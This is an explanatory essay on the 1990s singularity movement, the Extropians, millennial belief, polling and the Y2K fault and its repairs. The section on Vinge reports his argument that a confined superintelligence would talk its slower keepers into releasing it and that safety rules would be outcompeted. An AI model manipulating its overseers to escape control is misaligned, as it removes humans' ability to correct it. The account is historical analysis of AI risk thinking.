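# Millennial mood, Y2K and the "rapture of the nerds" critique of the singularity

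## The singularity idea and the people who held it in the 1990s

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence emerges and people can no longer foresee what happens next. The idea goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, but it gained an organised following only in the 1990s, much of it among programmers, researchers and science-fiction readers in California. Talk of the end of the human era was therefore spreading in the last years before 2000, a date to which many people, religious or not, attached hopes and fears. The date also brought the Y2K problem. Much software stored the year as two digits, and nobody could be sure what it would do when 99 became 00.

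In Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a line that SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* now includes in its definition. The approach of the millennium may have inflated early concern about superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field), discredited it, or done little of either. The answer depends on what the people involved believed, and their beliefs differed.

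### Good's argument

The worry predates the movement. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early ideas about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, suggested how machines might advance so far. His lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), described an "explosion" that would begin once a machine could design a better one. Good thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

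The version that later writers quote appeared six years afterwards in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which argued that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than any that people can design.
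3. Those machines could design better ones still. An "intelligence explosion" follows, human intelligence falls far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. The second step implies a next generation of machines, but not how large each improvement will be. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by ten units on some scale, and each later redesign achieves half the gain of the one before because the easy improvements have already been made. The gains then run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. A runaway requires each gain in intelligence to make the next gain easier by more than the problem gets harder. Each gain may well do so, but this is an assumption about machine design that Good did not derive from the definition.

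Good adds a condition at the end of the passage, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints in full. The machine will be the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom made this point. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

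He declined to speculate about what would come later, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines. "Who am I," he asked, "to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Vinge's paper

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He presented the paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

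Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with the people using them, might wake up as a single entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and since hardware had been improving at a remarkably steady rate, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He suspected that the human-computer route, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than the AI project most people imagined, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind.

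Vinge used an analogy to explain why superhuman intelligence would bring such a change. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would outpace us as we outpaced the animals, and they could use that speed to create still more intelligent minds. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He borrowed the word singularity for it. John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, though Vinge thought he had meant ordinary progress, not the superhuman intellect that Vinge considered essential. Science-fiction writers, Vinge wrote, had felt the effect early. They had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an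 opaque wall across the future".

If the claim about prediction is taken strictly, nobody can model what lies beyond the singularity, so nobody is entitled to promise either paradise or extinction. A looser reading, in which some things remain predictable, is easier to believe. A dog cannot follow its owner's reasons, but it can predict fairly well when it will be fed. Vinge took the claim loosely and described several possible futures.

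Some of the outcomes Vinge considered are grim. Physical extinction of the human race is one, and perhaps not the most frightening, since superhuman minds might keep human-like ones as components in larger systems. He also didn't think anyone could lock up a superintelligence. He compared it to a person confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that ten years of the prisoner's thinking take up about five minutes of theirs. Sooner or later the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would also make it less capable, and competition would favour the unsafe models. Laws against the research, he argued, would only ensure that someone else got there first.

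Vinge's hopeful passages are just as extravagant. Humans might become their own successors and enter a golden age, living as long as the universe can support. But Vinge thought a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person who began. He also allowed that the singularity might not happen. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers supposed, or designers might fail to manage the complexity of their own machines. In either case, the hardware curves would begin to flatten in the early 2000s. If the singularity was coming, he admitted, he would sometimes rather view it from a thousand years away than from twenty.

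### Three claims

Vinge's paper holds three claims, and in the 1990s people commonly ran them together:

- Superhuman machines will come soon, within a few decades.
- They will bring salvation. They will end death, disease and want, perhaps through uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a human mind to a computer.
- They may destroy us.

Any of the claims about timing, salvation and danger can be true while the others are false. A superintelligence might arrive in 2300 and kill everyone, or arrive in 2030 and cure many diseases while uploading remains impossible. The claims also depend on different evidence. The claim about timing is based on trends in hardware and guesses about how hard the software will be. The claim about salvation, at least in its uploading form, requires that a mind can run on something other than a brain, that someone can read a brain in enough detail, and that the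 copy counts as the person. The claim about danger depends on what the machine would want and whether anyone could control it. Ridiculing the hope of living forever inside a computer therefore gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would be safe or far off.

The claims are still linked psychologically. Anyone who hopes to be saved personally has a reason to want the early date to be right, because they would have to live until salvation comes.

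### The Extropians

Much of the talk about the singularity took place among the Extropians, a group of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits). Outsiders mainly noticed the theme of salvation in the group's ideas. The Extropians took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Max More, a philosopher born Max O'Connor in Bristol, led them from Los Angeles. More (1997) told newcomers in *Extropy Institute information* that the magazine *Extropy* had first appeared in 1988 and the e-mail list in 1991, and that the list was the Institute's most popular offering.

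The Extropian movement was small. McClellan spent a weekend with its Los Angeles members for *The Tomorrow People* (1995), a cover story in the British newspaper *The Observer*, and reported about 360 paid-up Extropians worldwide, with another 500 people reading the list. One member, who called himself Jay Prime Positive, discussed the several bodies he would like to own after uploading. Others had signed contracts with cryonics companies to be frozen at death in the hope of later revival. They had a special handshake and wanted to privatise the oceans. McClellan was writing to amuse, and twice set the scene as a Sunday "at the end of the millenium" [sic], but he also remarked that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. The members he met were worried about death, taxes and environmentalists, but he reported no worry about intelligent machines.

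The group reached more people than its membership suggests. *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay on the movement, reports that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, and lists among its well-known supporters Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had described uploading in his book *Mind Children* (1988), which was also Vinge's source for the hardware trend. Kurzweil, an inventor known for his reading machines for blind people, brought similar forecasts to a much larger public in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

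### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the youngest of these people, and his views changed the most. He was born in September 1979, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, so he was seventeen when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. His announcement, a message headed *Sites*, offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

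In a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed his 1997 argument for building a superintelligence quickly, though he warned that he did not trust his memory of the details. He had reasoned that life either has a meaning or has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect what we should do, and we should act as if there is a meaning. Humans have failed to find it and a superintelligence could, so we should build one. His answer to the objection that it might wipe us out was that doing so would then be the right thing to do, or else nothing is right and the objection has no force. He later came to see that the argument's weak point was the assumption that any mind able to work out what is right would be bound to do it.

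Fear was also a reason to want the singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. He argued that someone would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. Delay would also leave people then alive to die of old age, and he wanted to keep his four grandparents, who were all still living. He conceded that superintelligent machines might break humanity up for "spare atoms", but he didn't consider the danger a reason to slow down, and held that even this could be a goal worth sharing if something better came of it.

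Yudkowsky's view changed in stages. In November 2000, in a message headed *Re: AI safeguards*, he admitted that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, his term for AI that is benevolent by design, because he had taken objective morality for granted. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) set out how such an AI might be designed. By his own account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he did not conclude until late 2002 that his 1997 plans would have been fatal. He later became the best-known advocate of the danger claim, but until the end of 1999 he mainly argued for speed. Whatever effect the millennium had on the singularity's reputation, he had given few warnings by then that it could have affected.

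### The Rapture

MacLeod's joke refers to the Rapture, a belief held by some Protestants, above all American evangelicals, that Christ will suddenly take true believers, living and dead, up from the earth. They usually cite a passage in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians about believers being "caught up" in the clouds. In the most familiar version, which the preacher John Nelson Darby spread in the nineteenth century, the event may come at any moment, and those who remain must live through years of disaster before the end. Catholic, Orthodox and many Protestant churches do not teach this. To a sceptic, uploading looked like much the same thing, a sudden exit from the body, due any day, for people who had believed in it. Yudkowsky would have objected at least to the idea that it was only for believers, since his *Principles* denied the name Singularitarian to anyone who wanted a private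 singularity and was unwilling to share everyone else's fate.

### Dates, 1965 to 2001

- 1965: Good publishes the argument for an intelligence explosion.
- January 1983: Vinge writes about the coming change in the magazine *Omni*.
- 1988: Moravec's *Mind Children* and the first issue of *Extropy* appear.
- 1991: The Extropians open their e-mail list.
- March 1993: Vinge presents "The Coming Technological Singularity".
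- 1994: The Extropy Institute holds its first conference.
- November 1996: Yudkowsky announces "Staring into the Singularity".
- 1998: MacLeod publishes *The Cassini Division*.
- 1 January 2000: Yudkowsky publishes *The Singularitarian Principles* and, on the same day, "The Plan to Singularity", a proposal for an institution to bring the event about.
- 27 July 2000: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found that institution, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
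- 15 June 2001: Yudkowsky releases version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*.

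## Expectations of the end as the year 2000 approached

Millennialism is named after Christ's thousand-year reign before the final judgement in the Book of Revelation. Scholars of religion now use the word more broadly. *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopedia article, defines it as belief in "an imminent transition to a collective salvation", on earth or in heaven, which superhuman agencies will bring about. Salvation here means release from the unpleasant limits of human life. The definition contains no date, so it doesn't require any interest in the year 2000, which also mattered to many people who were not millennialists.

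### Where the singularity fits

Christians who take the thousand years literally disagree about when Christ will return. Premillennialists expect him before this good age begins. In the usual version, the world gets worse until he arrives to rescue believers, who can do little except be ready. The Rapture belongs to this tradition. Postmillennialists expect him at the end of the good age, which leaves people to build much of it themselves.

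These terms only suit Christianity, so the scholar Catherine Wessinger proposed others, which are explained in CenSAMM's dictionary entry *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021). Catastrophic millennialists think the present order must perish before a better one can replace it. Progressive millennialists think people can transform society by working at it, under divine guidance if they are religious. Avertive millennialists expect a catastrophe, but think people can still escape it and reach salvation if they respond in the right way. The entry also counts secular movements as millennial, and discusses strands of Marxism and the Nazis' thousand-year Reich. According to the website of PBS, the American public broadcaster, the catastrophic form makes sense to people who have suffered hardship or persecution, and the progressive form to people who are more hopeful about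 society.

The Extropians, mostly comfortable and very hopeful, are the easiest to classify. The Observer (1995) paraphrased Max More as saying that there may be no supernatural force in the universe, but that brain implants and robot bodies would soon make people "as gods". This is progressive millennialism without the divine plan. But progressive millennialism by definition involves collective salvation, and a cryonics contract preserves only one person. Kurzweil fits the definition better. The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality* describes him as a futurist who believes AI will soon let humans transcend biology, and he means humans in general. However, engineers still have to build his superhuman helpers, whereas a religious millennialist believes that the helper already exists and has a plan.

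Vinge is much harder to classify. The change he predicted is imminent and collective, and its agents are superhuman by definition, but he did not promise salvation. He thought the outcome could be anything from a golden age to extinction, whereas a millennialist is certain what will follow. A prediction of catastrophe with no better world after it falls outside the scholars' definition of millennialism, and we judge it like any other forecast of disaster.

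The avertive type suits Yudkowsky after 2000, who feared superintelligence but also hoped that a friendly one would end death. It is less suited to someone who only wants a superintelligence not to kill people. Such a person is no more a millennialist than an engineer who wants a dam repaired. Scholars such as James Hughes have applied the category to transhumanism as a whole, but it describes the hope of salvation much better than the fear of superintelligence.

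### What the polls found

Many Americans believed in the end of the world well before the year 2000 approached. Christianity Today's *Most Americans Say They Expect Christ to Return* (1984) reported a national Gallup poll in which 62% had no doubts that Jesus would come back. *The End of the World As We Know It*, a book on apocalyptic belief, cites a 1995 Gallup poll on whether the world would end. For the last years of the decade, the fullest source is Pew Research Center's *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role* (1999), a survey of 1,546 adults with a margin of error of three points. Cimino (1999), in *Current Research*, also summarised an analysis of recent surveys, and Leland (1999), in *Millennium Madness*, reported a *Newsweek* poll.

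| Date | Pollster | Belief | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 (reported) | Gallup | No doubts that Jesus will return | 62% |
| 1995 | Gallup | The world will end or "be destroyed" | 61% |
| 1998 | Peter D. Hart | Better than even chance of Judgment Day within 30 years | 25% |
| 1998 | Gallup | A religious event is likely to end the world in the next century | nearly 40% |
| 1992 to January 1999 | Yankelovich | The Second Coming will happen around 2000 | 20% |
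| April–May 1999 | Pew | Christ will definitely or probably return by 2050 | 44% |
| Autumn 1999 | *Newsweek* | The end times will come in the respondent's lifetime | 18% |

These numbers don't form a trend, since each row reports answers to a different question. They also don't agree very well. Pew found that 44% expected the return of Christ by 2050, while a few months later *Newsweek* found that only 18% expected the end times in their lifetimes, though many people in both polls could hope to reach 2050. Perhaps some respondents did not connect "end times" with the Second Coming, or were more willing to say "probably" about a distant year than about their own lifetimes. A single figure for American apocalyptic belief in 1999 could therefore fall almost anywhere between a fifth and a half, depending on the poll quoted.

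Only one of the questions was repeated later. In 2010, Pew Research Center again asked whether people expected Christ to return by 2050, and 41% did, compared with 44% in 1999. If the approach of 2000 had raised this belief, it should have fallen after the year passed, but it hardly changed. A 1989 poll with the same wording would make this argument stronger.

Expecting the end is also different from dreading it. In the same 1999 survey, 81% were optimistic about the next half-century for themselves and their families, and people who expected Christ's return were as hopeful as those who did not. Over two-thirds told Pew Research Center that the new millennium would be just another year on the calendar. The share worried about the coming of 2000 fell from 25% in April to 16% in a later round that year. Of that 16%, 43% named the computer bug and 17%, or under 3% of the public, named war or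 Armageddon.

Cimino reports that 28% of people aged 18 to 29 expected the Second Coming around 2000, twice the share among people over 65, although the young were no more religious. The analysts he summarises suspected that television and other popular culture explained the difference.

Gallup (1999) tracked fear of Y2K by asking national samples the same questions five times. The last sample had 1,010 adults and a margin of error of three percentage points. Gallup asked whether date-related computer mistakes would cause major problems, minor problems or none. It asked half of the last sample about stockpiling.

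| Date | Had heard "a great deal" about Y2K | Expected major problems | Had stockpiled food and water, or planned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | 39% | 34% | 26% |
| March 1999 | 56% | 21% | 39% |
| August 1999 | 64% | 11% | 36% |
| November 1999 | 70% | 12% | 40% |
| December 1999 | 67% | 7% | 42% |

People feared the Y2K fault less as they heard more about it, so publicity did not feed a panic. An Associated Press poll from the same month, cited by YouGov, found that 5% expected major problems, which suggests Gallup's last figure was not an outlier. Stockpiling still rose, but it is a poor measure of belief because water is cheap and a person who thinks a shortage very unlikely may still buy some.

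Question wording matters here too. On 28 December, Gallup asked 622 adults how likely it was that the Y2K fault would directly or indirectly cause major problems in the United States. *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (Gallup, 2000) reports that 37% thought such problems likely, five times the figure from nine days earlier. Only 7% said "very likely", and the other 30% said "somewhat likely". Respondents to the earlier question had to pick the outcome they expected, while those answering the later one could say that major problems were possible. The two results could both reflect a calm but uncertain public, 59% of whom also thought the warnings were a necessary precaution.

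### Heaven's Gate

A few people did act on an expectation of the end, and the best-known American case of the period, Heaven's Gate, used the language of technology. Marshall Applewhite, a former music professor, and Bonnie Nettles, a nurse, began preaching in the 1970s that they were the two witnesses foretold in Revelation. World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Heaven's Gate Timeline* describes their teaching that beings from an "Evolutionary Level Above Human" had marked certain people with "deposit chips", or souls, and would come to collect them by spacecraft. Members called the body a "vehicle" and the mind its "operator". They earned part of their living designing websites under the name Higher Source. In March 1997 Applewhite and 38 followers took their own lives, believing that a craft behind the comet Hale-Bopp would carry them to new bodies.

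Heaven's Gate's plan resembled uploading in that a mind would leave a poor body for a better one. The group used technical language, but nobody in it proposed to build the spacecraft or record a mind, and no discovery about brains or computers could have counted against the plan. Uploading may be impossible, but it depends on claims that researchers can investigate. The Extropians also differed from Heaven's Gate in wanting above all not to die.

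Heaven's Gate is weak evidence that the approach of the year 2000 prompted expectations of the end, because the group was already more than twenty years old by 1997. However, Applewhite dated the birth of Jesus to 4 BC, exactly two thousand years before the group's deaths, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project considers this significant. The project still advises caution about calling the group "millennial", since it never believed in a thousand-year reign. Under the wider definition, which includes collective rescue by superhuman agents, Heaven's Gate fits better than Vinge does.

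### How people at the time read the mood

In Salon's *Forget Your Computer—Worry About the Wacko Down the Street* (May 1999), Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster in California, described two millennium bugs, one in computers and one in people. The human bug was the tendency to put our greatest hopes and fears into the moment when the year changes, which he thought grew stronger when the new year had more zeros. He feared that the two would combine. Small computer failures might give religious fears a focus, and some fundamentalists were already treating Y2K as a sign and leaving the cities. A few fanatics might try to hasten the end through violence, as the Aum Shinrikyo sect had done with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995.

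Saffo's history is the weakest part. He described European peasants growing steadily more afraid through the 990s and connected this to the Crusades without giving a source. By his own reckoning, the crusaders set out nearly a hundred years later, a gap so long that the same reasoning could connect the fear to almost any later event. His admission that the general public had so far shown "only passing interest" in the millennium is better supported, because it matches the polls.

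Others overstated the mood. In September 1999 a computer consultant wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Y2K or Not Y2K’* (1999) that fear had reached "such a fever pitch" that no facts would calm it, but Gallup had just found that 11% of respondents expected major problems. "I expected to have a field day with millennial groups," J. Gordon Melton, who had studied small Christian groups for two decades, told Leland. "And there was nothing." The apocalyptic preachers were careful. Jerry Falwell, the best known of them, welcomed the rise in end-times sermons but would not name a date. Some enthusiasts had already moved on to 2033, two thousand years after the Crucifixion.

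Alex Heard, an editor at *Wired*, spent time with people who held millennial beliefs, and he counted the Extropians among them. His book *Apocalypse pretty soon* (Heard, 1999) includes a chapter on life extension called "Death, be not in my face", as well as "Welcome, Space Brothers". Kirkus Reviews singled out a Mississippi farmer whose red heifer was supposed to herald a new temple in Jerusalem, and "Gaiaists" who believed the planet was about to shake off the human race. In January 1999 Heard wrote to ask for a mention on the Extropians' mailing list, explaining that Max More and Natasha Vita-More featured prominently in the book and that it also covered Christian prophecy, UFOs and out-of-body travel. *Fwd* (McFadzean, 1999) passed on his letter.

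The grouping is fair as reporting, since all of these people expected a transformed world, but it hides a difference that Heard himself noticed. Most of his subjects were hopeful because they thought things were getting worse. *On our way to the technorapture* (Williams, 1999), a review of the book, notes that the life-extenders puzzled him because their hope came from thinking things were getting better. Two years earlier, a *New York Times* column by Ashley Dunn, which Sullivan (1997) copied to other readers in *MEDIA*, had contrasted the Extropians with the prophets of doom. Whether the Extropians looked like an end-time group depended a good deal on which groups a journalist compared them with.

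The claim that intelligent machines endanger humanity was also grouped with millennial themes, though less prominently. On 16 February 1999 Humanist, an e-mail list for scholars who use computers in the humanities, sent subscribers the digest *12.0431 millennarian dooms* (Kambouris, Meister and Witmer, 1999), which had three items. The first was a joke about a department that misunderstands "Y to K" and changes every Y in the calendar to a K, beginning with Januark. In the second, a literary scholar asked for a website with tools for virtual flagellation. The third announced a symposium at Indiana University on 6 March, "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was to introduce.

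The organisers of the symposium opened their notice with the year 2000 "rushing headlong towards us", but their argument didn't depend on the date. They drew it from several recent books claiming that desktop computers would surpass the human brain within a few decades, and then the whole of humanity. The organisers asked how likely this was, whether we should want it, and what might prevent it if it proved a calamity. They allowed that it might all be "groundless poppycock", but asked why leading publishers would then keep printing it. A reader who came to the notice straight from Januark would have needed some effort to take it as seriously as the organisers did, and we can't tell from one digest how many readers made that effort.

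### The Clock of the Long Now

Danny Hillis, who had built some of the fastest computers of the time, responded to the approaching millennium by trying to look past it. In *The Millennium Clock*, Hillis (1995) complained that people's idea of the future had stopped at the millennium since he was a child, so the future had been "shrinking one year, per year" for his entire life. People found even 2005 too far away to plan for, he wrote. He proposed a clock that would run for ten thousand years, ticking once a year, moving its century hand every hundred years, and sending out a cuckoo every thousand.

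Hillis attributed the expectation of an end only partly to the zeros in the date. He also pointed to graphs of population, carbon dioxide, internet addresses and memory per dollar, which all seemed to him to shoot up to an asymptote, a line that a curve approaches but never reaches, just after the turn of the century. He called that point "The Singularity" and described it as the end of everything we know. His account is a rare case of someone tying the idea directly to the year 2000.

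If the growth is exponential, the steep rise at the end of the graphs doesn't mark any particular date. If memory per dollar doubles every two years, then ten years before the end of any chart it is at one thirty-second of its final height, so the line looks flat for most of the page and nearly vertical at the edge. A chart that ends in 2000 puts the steep part near 2000, and extending the same curve to 2040 moves it to near 2040. Exponential growth has no vertical asymptote at any date. Some faster kinds of growth do, but a steep line near the edge of a chart isn't enough to show that the data follow one of them.

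By May 1999 the project had a foundation, with the writer Stewart Brand as president and Saffo among its backers, and an eight-foot working prototype. Wylie (1999), in *Millennium Clock takes the long view*, reported plans for a full-scale clock inside a desert mountain. Daily temperature changes could have powered it, but Brand wanted people to have to wind it, because people stop caring about a clock that nobody tends. He described the clock as "balance" and denied that it was penance for speeding up the world. Times Higher Education quotes Hillis as saying that the purpose was to get people thinking "past the mental barrier of the millennium".

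In *The myth of Y2K*, Hillis (1998) told *Newsweek* readers to expect minor failures, such as missed hotel wake-up calls and dog licences that failed to expire, rather than disaster. So a person could feel that the year 2000 was significant, take the singularity seriously and still expect Y2K to be only a nuisance.

### Did the mood carry the idea?

The order of events is evidence against the strong claim that the singularity became popular in the 1990s because the millennium was coming. Good published his argument in 1965, and Vinge was writing about the singularity in 1983, when the year 2000 was still what Hillis would call comfortably remote. Vinge's range of dates for it began in 2005, which suggests that he was not drawn to round numbers.

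It is still possible that the idea of a singularity was old but the millennial mood gave it an audience. But cheaper communication could have done that on its own. The first issue of *Extropy* had a print run of just fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, and the e-mail list grew out of the readers it attracted. Each printed copy costs money, while e-mailing a few hundred scattered enthusiasts costs almost nothing and lets them answer one another the same day. The computers on their desks were also improving fast enough for anyone to notice, which made a forecast based on hardware easier to believe in 1998 than in 1965. Neither change depended on the approach of the year 2000.

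The mood may even have worked against the Extropians. In April 1999 a message on their list, headed *MEDIA*, discussed a short piece in *Esquire* about living to 2099 in a world as senseless as the present one. The message's writer considered the piece good publicity, but thought that world-weariness and doubt about a better future were "part of the zeitgeist", and that anything much more cheerful would put readers off. The general public was more optimistic. Pew Research Center found that 89% expected science and technology to play a major role in making life better, up from 77% in 1996. Yet 62% said they would not want to live another hundred years even if they could. Weekly churchgoers were less keen on the idea than people who seldom or never went, which fits poorly with the view that the hope of endless life was a religious longing in a new form.

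Showing that the approach of 2000 helped the idea of the singularity spread would require a yearly count of singularity talk and a comparison group with the same computers and mailing lists but no approaching millennium. Nobody has such a comparison group, so the evidence shows only that the idea rose in the same decade as 2000 approached. The date did clearly give writers and organisers an occasion. Heard included the Extropians in the "end-time America" of the book's subtitle, and the Indiana organisers used the date in their opening sentence.

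## The two-digit year fault, its repair and what failed

Saffo's human millennium bug came from people's feelings about a round number, while the computer bug came from code that programmers had written decades earlier to save space. Other programmers could look for the computer bug, test for it by setting a clock forward, and remove it. Forecasters of Y2K therefore had some evidence to go on before the date arrived, which people predicting a superintelligence lacked.

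### Why programmers used two digits

The two-digit year began with punched cards. IBM's popular card had 80 columns, each holding roughly one character, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains in an oral history published by Columbia Engineering some twenty years after Y2K. A record with three dates would have used six of those columns to repeat the digits "19". Early computers copied the card layout, and many early databases were images of the cards. Bellovin thinks a programmer could by then have lengthened an 80-character record to 82, but nobody was planning that far ahead.

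Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve in the 1990s, had written programs with two-digit years himself and was proud of the space he saved. He reportedly told Congress in 1998 that it "never entered our minds" that the programs would last more than a few years. Martyn Thomas, who quotes the remark in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he knew the repairs first-hand but also had a professional stake in them.

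Two-digit years remained in use after memory became cheap, partly because a program that expected them couldn't simply read files with four-digit years, and partly because new software was built from old. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Department of Commerce, describes how programmers made new applications by modifying slightly older ones, so that very few systems were free of code or records from the 1970s and 1980s.

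Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer who later became the best-known voice on Y2K, told Columbia Engineering that he raised the problem with his boss in 1978. His boss told him to relax, because somebody would fix it in the next 22 years. This was a sensible answer for any one manager in 1978, but unfortunately it continued to sound sensible until the mid-1990s.

### What happens at 00

A program might calculate ages by subtracting one two-digit year from another. For someone born in 1965, it calculates 99 − 65 = 34 at the end of 1999, which is right. A year later it calculates 00 − 65 = −65. If the program can't store a minus sign, it records 65 and treats a 35-year-old as having reached pension age.

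Adding 100 to every negative answer corrects this case, turning −65 into 35, but two digits still can't distinguish people whose ages differ by a century. In 1992, according to Thomas, a school in Winona in the United States invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds, because she was born in "88".

Two-digit years also break sorting. A program that sorts records from 1998, 1999 and 2000 by the last two digits of the year puts the 2000 record first. If it then takes the last record as the latest, it picks the one from 1999. For this reason, an automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the news hour from 11 p.m. on New Year's Eve.

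The same arithmetic causes errors with expiry dates. If food that keeps until 2002 is checked in 1998, its date is stored as 02, which is lower than 98, so the program treats it as 96 years out of date. Petersen, Wheatley and Kellner-Rogers (1998), in *The Year 2000*, report that a Marks & Spencer computer in London had recently ordered tons of food thrown out because of this mistake. Thomas sets the story in the late 1980s and says the stock system rejected a delivery of tinned meat that expired in 2000. The arithmetic works in both versions, but the story had plainly changed as people repeated it.

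Many of the failures came before 2000, because a program could fail as soon as it had to handle a date in that year. One insurer sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. In December 1999 card machines in British shops began rejecting valid cards because they checked dates four working days ahead. Brown and Campbell, writing in November 1999, cite surveys suggesting that most firms had already had a Y2K failure and been able to fix it. This was evidence against the idea that everything would break at once at midnight.

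### The leap-year trap

The year 2000 held a separate trap for anyone who half-remembered the calendar. The rule has three parts:

1. A year that divides by 4 is a leap year.
2. A year that divides by 100 is not, even though it divides by 4.
3. A year that divides by 400 is a leap year after all.

1996 and 2000 were leap years, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. The exceptions for century years exist because the earth takes slightly less than 365.25 days to go round the sun. With all three parts of the rule, the average year has 365 + 1/4 − 1/100 + 1/400 = 365.2425 days.

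Programmers who knew only that every fourth year is a leap year handled 2000 correctly by luck, while those who also knew that century years are excluded, but not that years divisible by 400 are an exception, got it wrong. Thomas remarks that this second group may be vindicated in 2100, which will not be a leap year.

Leap-year errors could cause physical damage. At one aluminium plant, the control software subtracted the day of the year from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was 0. The program accepted only positive numbers, so the system shut down and damaged the plant. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time to switch to manual control. The US government took the 2000 leap day seriously enough to keep its Y2K council open until the day had passed, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

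### How the repairs worked

Remediation began with an inventory, because organisations had to find their programs before they could repair them. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas once addressed sixty IT directors from one large British group and found that none of them was confident of rebuilding their key systems without introducing errors. Staff had made corrections in private copies of the software and left without recording them.

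The organisation then decided which systems mattered most. Britain's Ministry of Defence identified over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical to its business, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). It reported that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work.

The cleanest repair was to expand every year to four digits, which left no ambiguity. But de Jager pointed out that a bank might have over 50,000 programs, and that the output of one is the input of another. Changing one program therefore meant changing the next, and eventually the supplier's programs as well.

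Expansion could also look hopelessly slow. The US Social Security Administration started on its 30 million lines of code in 1991, and Petersen and colleagues report that 400 programmers had fixed only six million by June 1996. At that rate, the remaining 24 million would take another twenty years. That projection assumed the work would never get faster, but automated tools got much better at finding and correcting dates, and Thomas says the cost of repair fell from a dollar or two per line in 1996 to a few pennies.

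Many firms chose a cheaper repair called windowing. The data keep their two-digit years, and the program works out the century from a "pivot" year. If the pivot is 20, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It then correctly calculates that someone born in 65 is 2000 − 1965 = 35 years old in the year 00. It also treats food that expires in 02 as still good in 98, since 2002 comes after 1998.

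A window covers only a hundred years, however. With the same pivot, a woman born in 1915 appears to have been born in 2015, so in 2000 her age is −15. Two systems that exchange dates also need the same pivot. If one uses 20 and the other 50, the first reads the year 35 as 1935 and the second reads it as 2035. On 1 January 2020 the original fault returns in the first system, which reads the new year as 1920. A sliding window, which moves with the current date, avoids this problem but still covers only a hundred years.

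Some organisations replaced their systems altogether, while others set the clock back. Setting it back 28 years keeps the weekdays and leap years right, because 1972 had the same calendar as 2000. However, the system then prints the wrong year in every date.

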